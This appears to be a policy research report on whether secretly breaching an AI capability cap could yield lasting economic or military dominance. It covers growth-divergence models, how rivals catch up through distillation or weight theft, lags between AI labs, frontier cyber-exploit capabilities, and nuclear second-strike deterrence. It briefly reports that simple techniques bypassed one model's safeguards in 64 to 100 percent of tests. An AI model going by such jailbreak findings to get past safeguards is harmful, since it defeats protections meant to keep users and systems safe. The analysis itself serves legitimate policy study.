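Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is (technology), how much of their economic work it does (deployment), and how many chips, data centres and power supplies they have to run it (hardware). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 therefore means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If x, z and h are the technology, deployment and hardware gaps and y is the income gap, the yearly changes are

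change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h),

change in z = ξ + λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0),

change in h = ψ + λ₃h + μy.

| Term | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Widen the technology, deployment and hardware gaps during the head start, then fade | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Closes the technology gap through copying if negative, widens it through AI-driven research if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
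| λ₂ | Closes the deployment gap as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Closes the hardware gap as the follower builds capacity | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Improves the leader's technology through experience of using it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Spreads AI more widely as it gets better | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Slows deployment that has outrun the hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
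| μ | Turns extra income into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A λ₁ of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affected it. The learning term contains min(z, h) because a bloc learns only from the AI it runs, and its hardware limits how much it can run.

If investment responds quickly to new technology, the income gap y is x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. If it responds slowly, the gap opens more gradually because factories and equipment take years to catch up with the technology.

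### Three routes to divergence

When the head start ends and φ, ξ and ψ have faded, the remaining terms determine what happens to the gaps. With plenty of hardware, they close if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

The first inequality means that the gaps tend to shrink on their own. The second means that this tendency is stronger than the feedback loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI.

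In this model, an intelligence explosion means that λ₁ is positive. Since λ₂ is always negative, λ₁λ₂ is then also negative and can't exceed βρ. Even a very small positive λ₁ therefore makes the gaps grow without end.

The deployment flywheel works without such self-improvement. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually double about every seven years, even though the follower copies the leader's technology just as fast.

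When hardware is short, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on chips. With fast investment, this loop of income, hardware and learning produces divergence if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

Suppose λ₁ and λ₃ are −0.2 and β is 0.9. If μ is 0.01, the left side is 0.009 and the right side is 0.038, so the gap closes. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap widens. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year, from roughly today's level to a wartime mobilization. A chip shortage would therefore not necessarily protect the follower, because the leader might be able to afford far more of the available chips.

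### The simulations

Sytsma drew the uncertain parameters at random and simulated 4,000 20-year races, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. During the head start, the leader gains ground in all three areas. In the middle of the range, a three-month head start puts it about 13 percent ahead in each area before any feedback, and a 24-month head start puts it at 2.7 times the follower's level.

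| Head start | Converge, fast investment | Converge, slow investment | Reach a 100-fold income gap, fast | Reach a 100-fold income gap, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the races converged however long the head start was, while longer head starts made a 100-fold gap more common. In the remaining races, the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. It would be odd to say that such a follower had lost for good.

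Of the 2,024 races that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for nearly all the others, which took longer. Only two came from the deployment flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, and reinvestment then takes over.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still change the outcome once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of two policies restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains and slows its AI research. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5 percent of the extreme cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8 percent of those without one. The milder policy, which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented it in 0.8 percent and 19.3 percent of those cases,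 respectively. The model does not cover how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would impose either policy.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosive cases, where the strongest policy worked about a quarter of the time if the follower used it sooner. It fits the other cases less well, because the strongest policy worked about equally well across the early starting points and a weak version averted only 30 percent of extreme gaps.

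### Why the percentages are not probabilities

These results depend heavily on the range for λ₁. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the races were self-reinforcing by assumption and could not converge. A little over half of the rest converged.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of how the results depend on the chance of self-reinforcement. About 78 percent of the self-reinforcing races reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcement only a 10 percent chance and accepted all the other ranges would expect about 13 percent of races to reach a 100-fold gap and about half to converge. Sytsma does not offer the shares as forecasts, but readers could easily take the finding that half the races ended in extreme dominance as one.

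The top of the range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in quality every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research might quadruple that rate, giving the leader an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress affects the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy its advances, which leaves about 0.5. But this 0.5 is a steady rate of gain, like φ, while λ₁ multiplies the gap. Using it as λ₁ makes the leader gain twice as fast whenever its logarithmic lead doubles.

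This kind of growth soon gives absurd numbers. With a feedback of 0.25 a year, a 20 percent income lead would become 100-fold in about 13 years and 270,000-fold four years later. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, fewer races would diverge, and the gaps in those that did would level off, though possibly at a very large size.

The design also largely explains why the share of converging races stayed stable. Sytsma drew the feedback terms independently of the head start, and in equations like these the feedback almost entirely determines whether a gap grows or shrinks. The simulations could therefore hardly have shown a longer head start turning convergence into divergence. They would not have captured that effect if, for example, a leader that got far enough ahead could permanently block its rival's access to chips.

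Two further assumptions favour the leader. The first is that its AI always stays under control, which rules out the disaster that might deter a breach. The second is that AI replaces human labour completely. Sytsma shows in an appendix that divergence remains possible without full replacement, but the speed of divergence could change a lot. The whole economy could run into the same human bottleneck as AI research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that still need people "weak links" and argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over most of them.

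Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this with a model based on past automation in the United States. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), they find that explosive growth is possible but weak links would delay it by 75 years. The paper is preliminary, and the history of machines that each did one job may be a poor guide to AI that can do most jobs. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found that forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, a few months' lead in AI would hardly affect national income.

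### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson describes a simpler economic route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, to produce still more output. In standard growth models where research raises productivity, this makes growth accelerate, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Doubling the workers and machines more than doubles output, because research advances too.

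Davidson illustrates the effect with an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two blocs that don't trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. The formula gives infinite output at time 1/(kY₀), which the larger bloc reaches first. Halfway to that point it has 67 percent of world output, and nine tenths of the way there it has 86 percent. Real growth would stop at some physical limit, but the smaller bloc could be economically negligible by then.

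A country that produces a quarter of world output, as the United States does, can't make its lead permanent by cutting off trade if it acts alone, because other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. The United States might also reach that share alone if its lead in AI brought gains as large as Britain's in the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but a leader whose economy doubled every year could soon make up the loss.

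Members of a winning bloc might worry that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government could prevent such a split, or a bloc with a shared ideology.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the technology would spread. AI companies would earn most by selling their systems to people who already have factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those people are abroad. If German firms used American AI to learn how to build advanced robots, the robots would be in Germany. Outgrowing the rest of the world would therefore require "a large and coordinated effort" to block profitable sales. Current American policy partly does the opposite. Although it restricts exports of AI chips to rivals,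 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan for "global dominance through technology exports".

Kokotajlo disagreed in the online discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, again arguing that copying would not speed up as much as research, so a copy would be obsolete before people elsewhere finished it. Davidson replied that followers would have AI to help them copy, but accepted that AI six months behind might not be good enough during a very fast intelligence explosion. They still disagreed about how fast the leader could build physical things. Once software progress slowed, other countries would get AI of similar quality. To stay ahead, the leader would by then need to have, or be close to having, more than half of the world's useful factories and robots. That might require its factories and robots to double in less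 than three months, and Kokotajlo thought such fast growth was much more likely than Davidson did.

A single company would have to expand even faster. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. If it took a year to double, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that the company would have better AI and more time than this calculation assumed, which made overtaking the rest of the world more plausible, but still thought it unlikely.

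Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop and the others could catch up. Davidson answers that the country could use its temporary lead to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. That would make the lead permanent if other countries could not take those resources from it. Winter-Levy's point about nuclear deterrence also applies here. The American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea.

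### What a breacher could expect

Both arguments imply that a breacher's long-term gain depends mostly on how the economy works after the breach. In Sytsma's model, if the feedback is weak, a two-year head start erodes just as a three-month one does, but from a larger initial lead. If the feedback is strong, either head start could grow into dominance, though the longer one would do so sooner. With a feedback of 0.25 a year, doubling the initial logarithmic gap makes a 100-fold income lead arrive less than three years earlier. A party deciding whether to breach would therefore care more about the strength of the feedback than about a few extra months undetected, but it would probably have to decide without knowing how strong the feedback was.

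If the follower can repeat the leader's progress after a fixed delay, the leader gains much less. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poor countries that adopt AI ten years after rich ones, while growth in the rich countries rises towards 18 percent a year. After 25 years, the poor countries' incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. The gap closes if the growth boost later fades, but remains if growth stays high everywhere. A rival three months behind an economy growing at 18 percent a year would have an income less than 5 percent lower. For a three-month delay to produce a 100-fold gap, the leader's output would have to double every two weeks.

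Secrecy would also deprive the breacher of some of the economic feedback. The leader Sytsma describes gains in technology, deployment and hardware together, but a company hiding a forbidden model could not sell it widely, learn from its customers or spend the revenue on chips. It would rely almost entirely on AI-driven research until it revealed the model. If the cap were well below AGI, a breach only slightly past it would not produce the kind of economy that either Sytsma or Davidson describes.

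## How rivals catch up

Sytsma and Davidson both found that a lead lasts much longer if followers copy slowly. A leader's technology spreads to its rivals, a process economists call diffusion, through several channels, some of which the leader can close fairly easily.

### Channels of diffusion

A rival can read about the leader's methods the day a paper appears, though it may need weeks or months to make them work at full scale. The leader can prevent this by not publishing. Researchers who change employers also take with them much of what papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a very large training run stable, and they can use that knowledge almost at once. Secrecy agreements only partly prevent this because nobody can check what someone remembers. Dividing a project so that few people understand all of it would help, but it would also slow the project's research.

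In distillation, a rival sends the leader's stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This can transfer a skill quickly, even if the rival never learns how the leader produced it. Because the rival needs access to the stronger model, the leader can hinder distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or no longer selling access. Distillation also can't easily transfer a skill that the stronger model refuses to show.

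Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, transfers the whole model at once. The thief still needs enough chips to run it, and doesn't get the methods, data and people that would produce the next one. Good security is the only real defence. An open-weight release gives everyone the weights legally, and the developer can't take them back or stop users from removing the model's safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less. But a leader can keep its weights private, and rivals learn nothing about what the leader has from an open release by a company that is behind.

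The fact that a capability is possible is harder to keep secret, because anyone who uses the capability openly reveals it. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini and the full o1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so this example doesn't show how much OpenAI's success sped it up.

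### Measured lags in 2026

The leading American companies are very close in capability. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch found that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the other three were roughly two to four months behind OpenAI. The uncertainty ranges of all four scores overlap, and the comparison excludes unreleased models.

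To measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the four-month figure seems to understate the lag.

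Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the lag had stayed between four and 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months.

CAISI's method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

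1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. The two models scored 97 and 100 percent on one mathematics competition, but 44 and 78 percent on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune the models more for public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models are generally more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

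Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That gap is in scores, not time, and when scores bunch together near the top of a test, a small gap can still represent months of work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

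| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic and Meta behind OpenAI | Calculated from Epoch's scores, May 2026 | 2 to 4 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, overall | Epoch, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese behind American models, overall | Epoch, since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | CAISI, May 2026 | 8 |
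| GLM-5.2, overall | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | Epoch, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Suppose a leader is L months ahead and a follower covers s months' worth of the leader's path each month. The follower catches up after L/(s − 1) months. With a six-month lead, that takes a year if s = 1.5 and never happens if s = 1. The lags in the table have been fairly steady, so most followers seem to be close to s = 1. They copy fast enough to keep pace with the leaders but not to overtake them, and they have less left to copy as they get closer.

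### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a company having a capability its rivals lacked. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. AISI confirmed that the model improved on earlier ones. It was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

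Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was closer to four months, because GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was about three months ahead of the trend. Some early comparisons found no gap because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

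The lead in general ability was smaller still. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports a calculation by Ramez Naam that put the model only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, though the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

How soon rivals caught up varied by skill. They may have needed only ten weeks to catch up in finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests. That fits Epoch's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws and that the large advance was in exploiting them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

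Rivals took longer to catch up on exploits. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap, so by the summer two companies had this level of ability, but Chinese developers did not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports July tests of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. It did so a little over three months after Mythos Preview first had.

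By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, claims that the model has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, not that it is equally good. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, so if Epoch counts from the model's release, the closed models it matched date from February or earlier, and it still fell short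 of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had this ability to itself for perhaps three or four months. If GLM-5.3 counts as having it, American companies kept it from everyone else for at most four and a half months, since GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August. If GLM-5.3 fell short, as Epoch's index suggests, they kept it for longer. Meanwhile, the organizations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that increase came from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might also have found many of the same flaws.

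An attacker with sole access could have used those months to attack software whose owners did not yet know about the flaws. The Mythos case can't show how much the attacker would have gained, because Anthropic used its lead for defence. It does show how quickly such capabilities become cheap. According to Epoch, by October GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

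The leaders had advanced further by then. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A rival that reaches last spring's level may therefore be no closer to the leader than before.

### The role of distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competing products, and both have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models anyway. It is unclear how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation.

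Kimi K3's results fit the idea that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why the model was so weak at exploits. American companies restrict that skill more than almost any other, so a developer that relied on copying would have few examples to learn from. Strong results on public tests and weaker ones on private tests would also fit a model that had learned to copy answers without gaining all of the underlying ability, but tuning for public tests would produce the same pattern.

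GLM-5.3 suggests that distillation doesn't explain all of Chinese progress. Within five months of Mythos Preview, Z.ai had a model that could build complete exploits, although Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Z.ai could have learned from other companies' models, but it probably also needed considerable skill of its own. None of this evidence shows how much of Chinese progress came from distillation.

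The share of a follower's progress that comes from distillation matters for a breach because distillation is among the easiest channels to close. If a follower got half its progress from distillation, it would take twice as long to make the same progress without it, and a seven-month lag could become fourteen months. If distillation supplied only a tenth, the lag would grow by less than a month.

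### After a breach

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects open models from around the world to approach today's frontier and become widely available. This forecast is reasonable for a market in which leaders sell what they build, but a party that breached a cap in secret would publish nothing, sell no access and release no weights. Its rivals would not know that the new capability was possible. They could still hire its staff or steal its model, but they would have to suspect something first.

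A cap would also stop the parallel work that makes rivals look like fast imitators. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, so OpenAI can't have built it in response. The lags in the table probably reflect, in large part, companies reaching similar results independently and slightly later. Rivals that had kept to a cap would have no models beyond it in training, so they would have to start from the limit when they discovered the breach. For both reasons, rivals would likely be further behind a secret breacher than the lags of 2026 suggest.

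Each month of that lag also matters more as progress speeds up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. AISI's estimate of open-weight models' lag in hacking fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 in 2026, but that was not enough to compensate. At the middle of each range, these doubling times imply that open-weight models went from being half as capable as the leaders to about 39 percent as capable. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon followers will match jumps as large as the one Mythos Preview made.

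On the other hand, the rivals in a cap would be stronger than most of the followers in the table. Chinese developers work under American restrictions on chip exports, and open-weight companies may run short of money. Interconnects expected funding problems at Chinese open-weight companies to begin as soon as late 2026 and to affect their models three to nine months later. A major company or state that had kept to a cap would still have its researchers, its data centres and any methods it had developed but not used, so it would resemble Google or Anthropic chasing OpenAI more than DeepSeek chasing the American industry.

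Such a rival could repeat the breacher's work at about the same speed. If it discovered the breach after six months and restarted at once, it would be about six months behind, but it would at least know that the work could succeed, which the breacher had not known. That knowledge would save little time if the breacher had only run a familiar method on more chips, but it could save a lot if the breacher had tried several uncertain ideas before one worked and the rival could find out which one it was.

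## Turning a lead in AI into power over a nuclear-armed rival

A state that breached the cap and stayed six months ahead would still face its rival's nuclear deterrent. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy gives this example in the 80,000 Hours interview, which expands on his 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article with Lalwani.

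Russia's position rests on its second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of AI lead by their effect on that ability. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence still works. A "strategic monopoly" overturns deterrence and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy.

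### The argument for dominance

Aschenbrenner expects the second kind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The argument for this has four steps:

1. Much better AI gives its owner new weapons, stronger cyberattacks and better intelligence about its rival's forces.
2. The owner can build and field these before the rival responds.
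3. Together they defeat or bypass the rival's second strike.
4. The owner's leaders are willing to act.

All four steps have to hold. In the worked example of a breach that could end the game, breaching was worthwhile if it had more than about a 14.5 percent chance of bringing permanent dominance. Even a party certain of getting its lead would need each step to be about 62 percent likely, given the steps before it, to reach that threshold. If each step is 50 percent likely, the chance of dominance is about 6 percent.

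In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon points out that if AGI may have any ability the laws of physics allow, one can imagine it defeating any defence, and discussing policy becomes pointless. Some limits seem safe to assume. For instance, no AI can predict which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. Edward Geist of RAND argues that finding all of a rival's weapons at once may be computationally intractable, however good the computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure about that.

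*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the opposite worry with a hypothetical case. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines goes on its first deployment. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, which is large but much less than a century. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same point as Delaney, that even very advanced AI might not bring dominance over a rival only slightly behind.

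### Fielding the advantage in time

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry that states may adapt too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI exposed a weakness in such a system, its owner might be unable to fix it in time. The paper recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. It acknowledges that this could set off a destabilizing arms race.

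Slow production also holds back the attacker. A missile defence programme that takes ten years today would still take a year if AI made every part of it ten times faster, and a rival six months behind in AI would catch up halfway through. The rival would also see the construction. To counter the defence, it might need only decoys or launchers that move more often, and neither requires AI as good as the breacher's.

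Software could give a rival less warning. A state might use better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, and its rival might never learn that anything had changed. But the state's armed forces would still have to learn to trust and use the results. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the impact of military AI depends mostly on this assimilation.

### Defeating the second strike

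Lalwani lists three ways to remove a rival's second strike. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or stop its surviving missiles in flight.

Each is very hard to do reliably. Submarines are quiet and have oceans to hide in, and one that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. China and Russia also move missiles by road. States can duplicate their command systems and isolate them from outside networks, and some have arranged to retaliate even if those systems fail. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders in case an attack destroys the government. Missile defence has to cope with decoys that cost less than interceptors, and Fearon notes that even a perfect defence would only encourage rivals to deliver weapons by other means.

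A first strike therefore has to succeed almost everywhere. Suppose an attacker had to destroy 50 targets and had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes were independent, at least one target would survive about 40 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent each, that would still happen about 5 percent of the time. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation against the real targets, so it would have little basis for estimating these odds. A single mistaken assumption could also make many of the attacks fail together.

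*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for how much a first strike must be worth before a state would attempt it. If V is the value of success, π its probability, D the damage from failure and I the cost of the attempt, striking pays when V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The table compares this threshold with the value at which a state in Tan's AGI race would rather lead than follow if the follower gets nothing. In the race, π is the chance that the AGI is safe. The table uses I = 10 throughout.

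| π | First strike, D = 100 | First strike, D = 1,000 | AGI race, any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 122 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 20 | 10 |

The prospect of damage deters a first strike because a state can avoid the damage by holding back. In Tan's race, holding back doesn't avoid the shared loss, so the loss doesn't affect the choice. The Lowy Institute has published a version of this argument, in which AGI's first-mover advantage removes deterrence and rewards whoever deploys first. But both arguments depend on the winner dominating completely. If the follower could still destroy the winner's cities, it would keep much of what it cares about, and its share might be well above zero.

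Experts have long disagreed about how close to perfect a strike must be. Many academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that destroying the rest would matter little. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI that improved a strike's odds without making it perfect could still make American threats more credible. What counts as unacceptable damage is a political judgement, and nobody can reliably predict how a leader would make it.

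### Could AI make missile defence cheap?

Pimpale thinks the sceptics underestimate economics, and that disarming a rival has remained out of reach mainly because overcoming all the obstacles at sufficient scale costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale estimates that by the mid-2030s, AI that automated most design and engineering could cut military costs tenfold and reverse this ratio for whichever state had it. Each extra missile would then cost the rival more than it cost the leader to stop.

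Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The $100,000 interceptor in Pimpale's example would need a hundredfold saving. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research, development and overheads make up 50 to 70 percent of spending, so eliminating them would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper components and production, where Pimpale does expect savings, and larger ones in defence work than in commercial work. A leader with a much bigger economy could also win at equal prices by buying more. The argument is therefore plausible for a lead of many years, but much less so for a lead of a few months.

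### Whether leaders would act

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe it and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Ethical and political scruples also matter, and they restrained the United States when it alone had the bomb. Pimpale replies that more precise weapons would kill far fewer people, which would weaken those scruples.

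Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely even if AI improved its prospects. The more likely danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that such fears could make states quick to strike even if the fears were unjustified. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two states could both expect to win the same war. A breach might therefore cause a nuclear crisis without giving the breacher the power its rival feared.

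### Gains that leave deterrence intact

A state leading in AI might get much of what it wanted without disarming anyone. Better missile defence, faster arms production, economic pressure and large-scale persuasion could give it leverage. Against a nuclear-armed state, though, Fearon expects that leverage to be limited on vital matters. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war even if it cared less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

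Winter-Levy says past attempts to coerce nuclear powers with sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have had very mixed results. AI might make such coercion more effective, especially through persuasion. Fearon accepts that little could resist a system able to persuade huge majorities of anything its owner wanted, but he finds the idea fanciful and expects AI propaganda mostly to spread distrust and division. That distrust and division could still weaken a rival considerably.

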